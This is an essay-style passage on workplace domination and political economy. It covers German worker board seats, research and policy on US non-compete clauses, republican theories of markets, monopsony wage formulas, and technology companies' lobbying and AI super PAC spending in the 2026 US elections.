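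Anderson can use Hale to answer the argument about voters. Workers do not negotiate the employer's authority clause by clause. The law supplies it as the default, much as marriage law once gave husbands power over wives who had agreed only to marry. Voters can change that default, but until they do, a switchman cannot use his vote to contest what his superintendent decides this afternoon. In Kansas the voters' representatives changed a part of it in 1903, but the Supreme Court struck down the change. Kolodny's argument is stronger now that courts let legislatures regulate employment, but it supports changing the at-will rule at least as much as it supports keeping it.

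### Workers on German boards

Anderson considers four protections for workers: the ability to leave, clear rules that bind managers, rights that no employer may override, and a voice in how the firm is run. She thinks the first three are not enough without some voice, and she offers Germany's system as one possible model. Böhm argued at length against such a system in 1951 because he wanted competition to discipline firms.

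Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. If an evenly split board ties, the chairman has a second vote, and the shareholders' side can choose the chairman. Workers have full parity only in coal and steel, under a law of 1951. Workers in smaller workplaces can elect works councils, which managers must consult before every dismissal.

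The most careful study of the boards uses a reform of August 1994. Until then, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for most existing ones. In "Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and shortly after the cut-off, and checked the result against another type of company whose rules had not changed. This design is strong because the companies were otherwise similar, and whether they had to have worker directors depended only on their age.

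They found no effect on wages or on workers' share of income. They also found no fall in investment, although economists had long predicted that owners would invest less if workers could claim more of the return. If anything, companies with worker directors built up more capital.

Giving workers half the seats may make more difference. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that large listed companies with equal representation traded at a stock-market discount of 31 per cent compared with companies where workers held a third of the seats. But the companies with equal representation are also the ones with more than 2,000 workers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the seats from that of size. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider (2018) used records from individual workplaces and found that equal representation protected skilled employees, but not unskilled ones, from layoffs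 when their industry did badly. The skilled employees earned about 3.3 per cent less, which the researchers interpreted as the price of insurance against layoffs.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jäger, Schoefer and Heining | A third of seats against none, for companies founded just before and after August 1994 | No effect on wages; investment no lower and perhaps higher |
| Gorton and Schmid | Half the seats against a third, in large listed companies | Market value 31% lower |
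| Kim, Maug and Schneider | Half the seats against fewer, when an industry is in trouble | Skilled workers keep their jobs and earn 3.3% less; unskilled workers unprotected |

Hale would have expected a seat on the board to raise wages by giving workers more bargaining power. The 1994 comparison suggests that a third of the seats gives them little, since the shareholders' representatives can always outvote them. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy (2022) reviewed the research on several countries and gave this as one explanation for the small effects they found. They also noted that the countries with such laws already had strong unions or informal ways for workers to be heard.

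Wages and investment are also an indirect test of Anderson's claim, because she mainly wants workers to be able to speak, complain and live as they like without fear of the boss. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) came closer to measuring that in Finland, where from 1991 a law gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Workers were no less likely to quit afterwards, and their health, their job security and their ratings of their jobs improved slightly at most.

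We can learn little from either country about the effects of board representation under at-will employment. A German employer with more than ten workers generally needs a reason to dismiss one who has been there for six months, and the worker can challenge the dismissal in a labour court. Both groups in the 1994 comparison had this protection, with or without board representation. Hedges had neither board representation nor a way to challenge his dismissal in court, and he probably needed the legal challenge more urgently.

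## Non-compete clauses and whether competition removes domination

Hedges, the Kansas switchman, could at least offer his skills to another railway. Many American workers have since signed away that option through non-compete clauses, which bar an employee who leaves a firm from joining a competitor or starting one, usually for a fixed time and within a fixed area. Elizabeth Anderson's criticism of private government mostly concerns workers who stay, while these clauses restrict workers who want to leave. Smith, Böhm and Pettit all believe that people escape one another's power when they have others to deal with. If they are right, workers should do better where employers cannot use non-compete clauses.

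Employers use non-compete clauses for many kinds of workers, not just executives with trade secrets. *Noncompete Clauses, Job Mobility, and Job Quality* (Young, 2024) mentions taxi drivers in Austria, dog groomers in Hong Kong and sandwich makers in America. Nobody knows exactly how many people have signed one. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) cites a 2014 survey in which 15 per cent of American workers said they had and another 30 per cent were unsure. The researchers estimated the true figure at 18 per cent. A 2022 survey gave 11.4 per cent. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than a quarter of private-sector workers are subject to noncompete agreements* used a survey of employers to estimate a figure of at least 27.8 per cent, about 36 million people. Employers know what their contracts contain, but the institute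 had to make assumptions about how many of each firm's workers had signed.

### What happened when the law changed

American states decide how far their courts will enforce non-compete clauses. Johnson and colleagues tracked every state's rules from 1991 to 2014. Judges made nine-tenths of the changes. Because judges have to follow precedent, they respond less than legislators do to the state of the economy, which makes it easier to separate the law's effect on earnings from the economy's. The researchers compared the change in earnings after each legal change with the change in states where the law stayed the same.

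Three other studies look at bans on non-competes. *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, by Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr, studies Oregon, which banned the clauses for hourly workers in 2008. Young studied a 2006 Austrian law that banned them only in new contracts and only for people earning less than about €2,100 a month, which let him compare workers just above and below that limit. *The Early Labor Market Impacts of Minnesota's 2023 Non-Compete Enforcement Ban* (Narayan and Nunn, 2025) compares Minnesota with a weighted mix of other states whose pay had previously moved in step with Minnesota's.

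The cleanest design is the experiment in *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2024), which randomly included a non-compete in some of the roughly 14,000 job offers that two finance firms made to freelance recruiters.

| Study | Change in the rules | Job moves | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Strict enforcement instead of lenient | Fewer | About 2% lower |
| Lipsitz and Starr | Oregon ban for hourly workers | More | 2–3% higher |
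| Young | Austrian ban for lower earners | 16.3% a year instead of 16.0% | No effect on overall pay growth |
| Narayan and Nunn | Minnesota ban on new clauses | No effect found | No effect found |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Clause removed at random | 30–57% more between the two firms | 12–16% more from the two firms together |

The first two effects on pay look small partly because they are averages that include the majority of workers, who never signed a non-compete. Lipsitz and Starr estimate that the Oregon ban may have raised pay by as much as 14 to 21 per cent for those who had signed, though they think the true figure is lower. The gains also took time. According to *How Noncompete Agreements Stifle Workers*, from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, hourly pay in Oregon was up 6 per cent five years after the ban.

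The evidence from Minnesota is limited. Narayan and Nunn had about a year of data, old contracts remained enforceable, and their main estimate for new hires was consistent with pay rising or falling by 3 per cent. Young's Austrian results are harder to dismiss because he had records for nearly every worker. But he points out that Austrian clauses could bar moves only to close competitors, that lower earners mostly changed industry when they changed jobs, and that a public body gave every employee free legal advice. A non-compete matters much less under those conditions.

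The clauses may also help some people. Employers say they need them to protect secrets and to make training worthwhile. Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn (2026), in *The Impact of Noncompetes on Wages and Job Tenure*, found that in the four years after workers signed one, wages grew more slowly for the less educated and faster for the more educated. But in their experiment, Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that removing the clause led to information leaks, or that recruiters had accepted it in return for better pay. Many recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended.

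A non-compete can also keep workers from changing jobs without going to court. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation that campaigns against the clauses, gives the example of a temporary packer at Amazon who earned $13 an hour. A judge would be unlikely to enforce such a clause, but a cautious worker still obeys it and a cautious rival declines to hire her. The employer's power has measurable effects even if the employer never uses it, as Pettit would expect.

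### The federal ban and what replaced it

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-compete clauses in the United States. Its chair, Lina Khan, defended it as more than a way to raise wages. Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule* quotes her argument that taking away people's economic liberty "also robs them of all sorts of other freedoms", including speech, religious practice and the right to organise. Her argument closely matches that of republican theorists, but studies of non-competes have measured job moves and pay, and a worker's freedom to speak is much harder to measure.

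The rule never took effect. On 20 August 2024, two weeks before it was due to start, a federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide, ruling that the FTC had no authority to issue it. The agency appealed, but after the change of president it voted 3 to 1, on 5 September 2025, to drop its appeals. In February 2026 it removed the rule from the federal code, as the timeline in the Federal Register records. Its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the rule would have cancelled thirty million private contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The agency now pursues individual employers instead.

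Ferguson's point about the contracts resembles the 1897 German court ruling that held the Saxon pulp maker to his cartel agreement. Böhm replied that such a contract also affects people who never signed it, and the evidence on non-competes supports him. Johnson and colleagues studied local labour markets that straddle a state border. When one state made the clauses easier to enforce, workers on the other side of the border changed jobs less and earned less, although the change in the law did not apply to them.

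Ferguson's other objection is stronger, because the states have been active. Four states (California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma) ban the clauses completely and 34 restrict them, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *State Noncompete Map*. Washington will join the four on 30 June 2027 under a law of March 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) explains that the law cancels existing clauses as well as new ones. Narrower bans are easier to evade. Lipsitz and Starr report in ProMarket's *Banning Noncompete Agreements Benefits Low-Wage Workers* that workers in Oregon became 4 to 5 per cent more likely to receive a salary after the state's ban, and this change let employers keep using the clause for some of them.

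Congress has so far passed no law restricting non-competes. On 1 September, the Office of Congressman Scott Peters announced that a Democrat and a Republican had reintroduced a broad ban with some exceptions (*Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*, 2026). In October, another bipartisan pair proposed a ban for people earning below a threshold, reportedly $100,000 a year (EconoTimes, *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers*).

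### Competition as a constitution

The student in Mantzavinos's dialogue tells Pettit that republicans have neglected domination in markets. The political theorist Robert Taylor tries to fill this gap in *Republicanism and Markets*. He argues that republicans have copied their remedies for private power from their remedies for state power. Against the state they want votes, tribunals and rights, because few people can leave a country. Firms and marriages are easier to leave, so he thinks leaving should be the main remedy for domination there.

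Taylor models leaving a job on divorce. If a husband knows that his wife can leave, he has reason to listen when she complains, so she benefits even if she stays. A boss is in the same position if his workers can move to equally good jobs. He may threaten to dismiss one of them for joining a union, but the threat has no force because she would lose nothing. Pettit had already written that in a well-functioning labour market "no one would depend on any particular master". Taylor goes further and calls perfect competition "a translation of the rule of law into the economic sphere". A firm in such a market has to pay the going wage whatever its owner wants, much as a judge has to apply the law.

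Taylor thinks a bare right to leave is not enough and can do harm. No-fault divorce left some housewives worse off, because their husbands could now threaten to leave them penniless. When only a firm's most employable workers can move, their departure reduces the influence of the colleagues who stay. So he wants the state to pay for exit as well as permit it, through relocation vouchers, start-up grants and a basic income. He also wants vigorous antitrust enforcement. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, which had roughly the effect of a non-compete without requiring the engineers to sign one.

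The other half of Taylor's programme would alarm Anderson. He suggests employment at will for everyone and an end to union contracts that require a good reason for dismissal, because such contracts protect people who have jobs from people who want them. He warns that a government that attacked unions without making it easier to leave a job would increase domination. But abolishing a protection costs the treasury nothing and a basic income costs a great deal, so a legislature could easily do the first and stop there. He also concedes that a union may be the best available protection for farmworkers who are in California illegally and fear asking the state for anything.

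### How much power over wages employers have

Economists can measure how far a labour market falls short of Taylor's ideal by the elasticity of labour supply to a firm. This is the percentage by which the firm's workforce grows when it raises its wage by 1 per cent. The elasticity is low for a firm with monopsony power, because few workers come or go when its pay changes.

Suppose each worker adds $25 an hour to a firm's revenue, and the firm employs 100 people at $20. If e is 4, a raise of 1 per cent costs it an extra 20 cents for each of the 100, or $20 an hour. It also attracts four more workers, who each bring in $5 more than they cost, or $20 in all. Gain and cost are equal, so the firm has no reason to move from $20. The general rule is

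wage = worker's product × e / (1 + e).

| e | Wage | Firm keeps per hour | Staff it would lose by cutting pay 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.50 | $12.50 | 5% |
| 2 | $16.67 | $8.33 | 10% |
| 4 | $20.00 | $5.00 | 19% |
| 9 | $22.50 | $2.50 | 37% |
| 24 | $24.00 | $1.00 | 71% |
| 99 | $24.75 | $0.25 | 99% |

As e rises, the wage approaches the full $25 and the firm loses its control over it. A non-compete lowers e. From a starting wage of $20, the 2 per cent loss that Johnson and colleagues found corresponds to a fall in e from 4 to about 3.6. They also estimate that ending enforcement everywhere would raise average earnings by 3.5 to 13.7 per cent, which in the example would raise e from 4 to between 4.8 and 10. That range is very wide, and the estimate extrapolates beyond any change that has actually happened.

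Monopsony used to suggest a mining town with one employer. Cetty argues in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* that critics of Anderson still rely on this picture when they say that workers can simply quit. In the newer theory, a firm has some power over wages even in a large city, because looking for work takes time and people care about the commute, the hours and their colleagues.

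Researchers disagree about how much power employers have over wages. José Azar, Steven Berry and Ioana Marinescu (2022) used applications on an American job website to estimate the elasticity of labor supply to a firm (e) at about 4.8, which means workers receive about 83 cents of each dollar they add. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein (2022) used the accounts of American manufacturing plants and found that workers receive 65 cents, equivalent to an e of about 1.9. Arindrajit Dube and three colleagues (2020) found an e of only about 0.1 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Taken literally, that would leave workers 9 cents of each dollar, even though they can switch to another client in seconds.

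The last figure suggests that something is wrong with the formula or with how people apply it. The formula assumes that a firm knows e and lowers pay as far as e allows. Workers may also respond slowly to a change in pay, so an estimate over a few days makes them look more captive than they are. Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen (2021) compared 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that studies of how workers react to pay imply much more employer power than studies of how pay changes with the size of a firm. One explanation they offer is that institutions such as minimum wages and unions keep employers from using all the power they have. If so, the lower estimates of power partly reflect the kind of protection that Taylor wants competition to replace. Few of the estimates are close to the last row of the table.

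### When leaving costs nothing

On Taylor's argument, if e were 99, the worker would get almost all of the $25, and no employer could underpay her or use threats about pay to keep her. That would be a large gain, and the studies of non-competes give some reason to think that smaller increases in competition bring smaller gains of the same kind.

But e describes a workforce as a whole, not each worker in it. A firm whose young staff come and go may have a high e and also employ a woman who cannot move because she looks after her father nearby. If her manager knows this, he has a hold over her that e does not measure. The formula also leaves out how long a dismissed worker takes to find the next job. Ten weeks without pay costs a full-time worker on $20 an hour $8,000, so someone with twenty possible employers may still be afraid of losing her job. Cetty notes that most replies to Anderson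 assume full employment, which the economy rarely reaches.

Some restrictions on workers would remain even under full employment. If searching bags saves every shop money, every shop may search them, and an assistant who objects can't escape the search by changing employers. In a perfectly competitive market she could still find a shop that doesn't search, if she accepted lower pay to cover what it loses through theft. A republican who follows Pettit need not worry much about this choice, because no one is imposing the search at will. The bargain is still worse than she would like, perhaps much worse if she is poor.

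### Free to choose a master

Without the basic income, though, even this worker has to sell her labour to somebody. The Knights of Labor complained of this structural domination, and Alex Gourevitch, the political theorist who has done most to revive their writings, has taken up their case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the argument in a form that is awkward for Pettit. No employer has any power over a person without property who has not yet taken a job, yet she is not free to refuse to have an employer. Her unfreedom therefore cannot come from the power of a particular boss.

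Nicholas Vrousalis, a philosopher who defends a Marxist account of exploitation, imagines a man stuck in a pit and a passer-by who could easily pull him out but will do so only if he signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis thinks the passer-by dominates the man and profits by it. If ten passers-by compete, they should undercut one another until the man pays for little more than the use of the rope, so competition removes most of the extortion. Competition among owners removes less. Even at an e of 99, when workers get nearly all that their own labour adds, owners still collect a return on their machines, because there are not enough machines for everyone to have one. Whether this return is tribute or a fair reward for saving depends on how the owners acquired the machines, which cannot be settled by Taylor's argument or the wage formula.

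William Clare Roberts, a political theorist, finds a different complaint in Marx, that the market dominates everyone in it, including employers. *Capital* describes how twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours, saying that competition prevented them from doing so voluntarily. Böhm praised competition for taking away private power, and here the power it took away was the firms' power to limit the hours out of humanity. On Roberts's reading, a firm under this pressure resembles a slave in one respect, because its own judgment about what to do hardly counts. It cannot appeal against the market, and can only sell something better or cheaper, which adds to the pressure on everyone else.

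Pettit and Frank Lovett, another republican philosopher, reply that domination needs an agent. Bad weather may ruin a farmer, but it does not dominate him, because it does not subject him to anyone's will. As Lovett puts it, "to be dominated is to have a master". On their account, social structures give some people the means to dominate others but do not dominate anyone themselves. Rafeeq Hasan objects that this leaves no essential difference between a slave owner, who has law and custom behind him, and a bandit with a gun. Pettit and Lovett can answer that the difference, though one of degree, is very large, because the slave owner's power lasts much longer and covers far more of his victim's life.

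The comparison with weather works less well because people made the laws of property, and Robert Hale had already shown how those laws compel a penniless worker to seek factory work. Pettit can therefore identify an agent, the state that makes and enforces the laws. If citizens control the state, he can say that the worker without property suffers an injustice but not domination. If they do not, the state dominates her. This reply answers more of Gourevitch's case than Pettit's critics allow, but it is still an odd description of her position, since the person she will have to please at work is her employer.

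The choice of remedy matters more than how we describe the problem. A basic income large enough to live on would meet Gourevitch's objection, because a worker could then refuse every employer, and Taylor and Pettit both support one partly for that reason. It would do little about Roberts's complaint, and neither would the cooperatives that the Knights wanted, since worker-owners who shortened their own hours could lose customers to competitors who did not. The potters needed a rule that also applied to their rivals, and in 1864 Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries.

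## Technology companies' political spending and the turning of wealth into political power

The Staffordshire potters got their Factory Act by petitioning Parliament, which is a form of lobbying. Most remedies for private power, from railroad rate regulation to merger control, need a government willing to rule against rich companies. Pettit's defence of the state also assumes that citizens share control over it. If a few companies have far more influence than everyone else, that defence fails and the refeudalisation the ordoliberals feared has begun. The large American technology companies are a good place to look for this because they are among the richest firms in history and must disclose part of their political spending.

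### The Medici vicious circle

Florence was a republic before the Medici, a family of bankers, came to run it in their own interest. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, uses their name for a process in which money buys political power and political power makes more money:

1. A company gains market power, perhaps through a better idea or a head start.
2. Its profits rise above the competitive level, so it can afford to spend on politics.
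3. It also has more to lose, because angry voters or a better-connected rival may try to take those profits away.
4. It pays for influence and obtains rules that keep competitors out.
5. The protected profits pay for more influence.

Zingales accepts that companies seek temporary market power, since the hope of gaining it drives much innovation, but he worries about those that defend their lead by lobbying. According to ProMarket's summary of the paper, companies in competitive markets mostly avoid lobbying because their profits are thin and each would pay the full cost for a small share of the benefit.

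His main historical case is the East India Company, which began in 1600 with a monopoly meant to last 15 years. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough shares in the competitor to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the monopoly. The company kept at least part of its monopoly until 1833 by such means and by bribes.

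Lobbying and campaign donations leave public records, but other channels of influence, such as the prospect of a job, are harder to count. Zingales points out that officials take this prospect seriously only if they expect the company to survive, so in the financial crisis JP Morgan could offer it more credibly than Citigroup. In 2012, the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found a way to measure the value of government connections. Lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients had been paying for access as well as expertise.

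Companies also pay for research. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, listed 329 public policy papers published since 2005 that Google had funded in some way. The list does not show that the money changed any conclusions. It also raises a similar concern about funding, because Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, had helped pay for the group's work on Google.

Control of information may matter more than either. Makris and Lubinski, two competition scholars who draw on the ordoliberals, recall that when New York's mayor proposed a cap on Uber's cars, the company added a feature to its app that let customers send the city an objection with one tap. They also cite Meta's decision in early 2024 to stop recommending political posts to users who had not asked for them. Meta reversed that policy a year later, and its users had no say in either decision. In an experiment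 on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, and the researchers estimated that it brought out about 340,000 extra voters. There is no evidence that the company has ever reminded only one party's supporters, but its ability to do so is enough to count as domination on Pettit's definition.

The state may also come to depend on a supplier. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk answered that his company SpaceX would begin to retire its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft that could carry NASA astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. The quarrel also supports an objection from AIER, a free-market research institute, that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger of a government that controls companies. Technology companies that give large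 sums to a president's inauguration may be buying favours or paying to avoid punishment, and the filings do not show which.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

Issue One, which campaigns for less money in politics, adds up the spending in the lobbying reports that companies must file. Its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts eight companies' lobbying spending in 2025 at $71 million. The total leaves out Apple and Amazon, and Amazon is among the biggest spenders in Washington.

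| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | up 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | up 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | $8.3 million | down 20% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | nearly eight times as much |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | up 70% |
| Snap | $1.02 million | up 7% |
| X | $0.72 million | none |

Lobbying spending kept growing in 2026. In the first half of the year, 11 companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million, 10 per cent more than in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Alphabet alone paid for 111 lobbyists between April and June. From July to September, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI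 Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

Meta's lobbying at the end of 2025 covered children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips, according to filings reported in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (2025) describes companies backing a long federal ban on state AI rules while Congress was considering it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which Issue One counts among the industry's biggest wins. The companies thus got from one man part of what the Senate had refused them in a public vote, as Pettit's case for a mixed constitution predicts.

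ByteDance spent a record $10.4 million on lobbying in 2024, the year Congress passed a law forcing it to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Trump repeatedly postponed the deadline, then brokered a sale to a group that included several large American investors.

Issue One, a campaign group, reports other episodes that look worse. Meta tried to add immunity from lawsuits to a bill on children's safety, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, got a seat on a White House advisory council within hours of losing two jury verdicts. But a campaign group has reason to present such events as bought influence. The filings show what companies paid and which bills they lobbied on, but not what would have happened without the money.

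American technology companies also lobby heavily in Brussels. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, summarises a *Financial Times* analysis which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with European Parliament and Commission officials than any single European company did. Meetings are better evidence of access than of success, though. For example, the same companies lobbied hard against the Digital Markets Act, but the European Union still adopted it in 2022.

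### The midterm elections of November 2026

American companies may not give directly to candidates for federal office, but they and their owners can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a committee that spends money on elections without coordinating with the candidates. In the 2024 elections, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, used a huge fund to attack candidates who favoured strict rules for the industry and to support sympathetic candidates in both parties.

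Leading the Future copied the method for AI in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its other largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

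According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the two sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The table also includes two other large contests, one involving the cryptocurrency industry and one from California.

| Contest | Main spending by the industry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
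| South Carolina, US Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Ohio, US Senate | Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |
| California Assembly, 67th District | Interest groups, chiefly Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $9.2 million for Mark Pulido and against Ada Briceño | Pulido won |

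Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. White (2026) breaks this figure down in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The candidates Fairshake backed won all 74 races in which they were already favourites, but 10 of the 18 contested races, little better than chance. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

The spending itself also became a campaign issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, whereas Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, but its count is consistent with how the AI networks spent their money. By late October the networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races,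 and Sledge's sources thought the networks had realised how unpopular they were. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In California the spending seems to have worked. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on state legislative races and that nearly all their favoured candidates won. Briceño's own polling had put her well ahead before the advertisements began. A campaign's private poll is weak evidence, but money plausibly has more effect in a state primary, where voters know little about the candidates and the other side can barely afford to reply. Two groups supported mainly by Meta, Google, Larsen and the investor Tim Draper accounted for 30 per cent of all outside spending on legislative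 races. The legislators elected in these races will vote on the state AI rules that the industry had failed to get Congress to ban.

White thinks much of Fairshake's influence over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it, which election results don't capture. If a senator drops a bill because a super PAC might attack her, the super PAC has influenced her without spending any money against her. Fairshake's losses in November probably reduced that fear, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

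### Do merged companies lobby more?

Big companies lobby more than small ones, but they also do more business, so comparing them reveals little about market power. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) instead followed companies that merged, using a sample of about 15,000 American companies, nearly all publicly listed, between 1999 and 2017. If two companies merged at any point, the researchers added together their lobbying and revenue for the whole period, so a merger could not raise the total just by combining two budgets. They also held combined revenue constant.

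After an average merger, lobbying rose by between $70,000 and $180,000 per half-year, depending on the method, or 15 to 35 per cent of what merging companies usually spent. The increase was larger when the companies came from the same industry. The paper's estimates imply an increase of about $83,000 per half-year for a group of companies from one industry and $50,000 for a group from five. Among companies below the median size, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Merged companies were also 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, a large increase given that only 8 per cent of companies lobbied at the start. Donations through the companies' own political committees rose by only about $8,000 a year, and this increase was not reliable.

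The researchers checked two other explanations. Companies might lobby to get a merger approved, but spending did not rise much in the six months before a merger. Merged companies might attract more hostile attention from politicians, but they did not talk more about political risk in calls with investors. A harder problem is that companies choose when to merge, and a change in technology could lead them both to merge and to lobby. The researchers' second method uses economy-wide waves of mergers that affected some kinds of company more than others. It gave similar results, which reduces this doubt but does not remove it.

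Their explanation is that competition erodes much of the gain from lobbying. Suppose a tariff on a foreign substitute lets producers charge $1 more for any given quantity. In the model, n identical companies with no fixed costs make a joint profit of n × m² / (n + 1)², where m is the gap between the cost of a unit and the most that any buyer would pay. The tariff raises m from, say, $10 to $11, and the formula gives profits in millions of dollars.

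| Companies in the market | What the tariff is worth to all of them | What it is worth to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.25 million | $5.25 million |
| 2 | $4.67 million | $2.33 million |
| 3 | $3.94 million | $1.31 million |
| 20 | $0.95 million | $48,000 |

The middle column falls because rivals compete away part of the gain. The last column falls faster because each company shares the remaining gain with all the others and would rather let them pay the lobbyists. The first draft of *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2021) put more weight on this second problem, which a merger solves by putting one company in charge.

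The merger study measures what companies spend, not whether they got their way. Cowgill and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, however, which found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. That paper compared whole industries, which differ in many other ways, so the merger study is the better test of cause and effect. But if consolidation were the main source of political power, the comparison across industries ought to show a strong relationship too.

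### Why there is so little money in politics

In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies donate so little to politics. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the American elections of 2000. Defence contractors and their employees gave more than $10 million, while the government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from the industry in a year. The three argued that companies would give far more if donations bought policy at that price. They also reviewed about forty studies of how legislators vote, and in roughly three-quarters of cases donations had no significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one expected. They concluded that people mostly give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

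This is a problem for Zingales's argument, and the larger sums of 2026 do not remove it. Meta's record lobbying bill for 2025 was little more than an hour's revenue. But most corporate influence does not come through donations. In the merger data, 90 per cent of the companies that both lobbied and donated spent more on lobbying, which usually concerns details that never come to a recorded vote. Influence may also cost little because lawmakers respond to what a company could spend. Anyone who holds this view should be able to say what would count against it, and the 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws is surely some evidence against it.

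Some of the most successful lobbies have no large companies in them. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it put the biggest banks under the new agency but exempted most car dealers, over President Obama's objections. Every congressional district has some of the country's thousands of dealers, and they tend to know their representative. American farmers, who run about two million farms, received about $46 billion in direct government payments in 2020, a record. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained how farmers get around the problem in the last column of the table. Their associations sold members insurance and other services, so farmers joined for the services and their money also funded the lobbying.

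### What a breakup would change

Simons and Eucken expected smaller companies to have less influence over the state. In the model, splitting a monopolist in two lowers the tariff's value to the industry by only 11 per cent, and splitting it in three, as the Allies roughly did with IG Farben, lowers it by 25 per cent. If the successors form a trade association that shares the cost of lobbying, they will lobby nearly as hard as before. Simons's limit of 5 per cent of the industry per company would leave at least twenty companies and cut the tariff's value by more than four-fifths.

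Cowgill and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies in competitive industries tend to lobby through trade associations, while those in concentrated industries tend to lobby by themselves. Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, while the trade associations TechNet and NetChoice together spent $500,000. In 1919, eight years after the breakup of Standard Oil, its former parts and their competitors founded the American Petroleum Institute, which still lobbies for the industry. Their cooperation in the First World War probably contributed more to its founding than the breakup did. A breakup might even increase the number of lobbyists, because companies that start lobbying usually continue. In the merger data, such companies lobbied in 87 per cent of later half-years.

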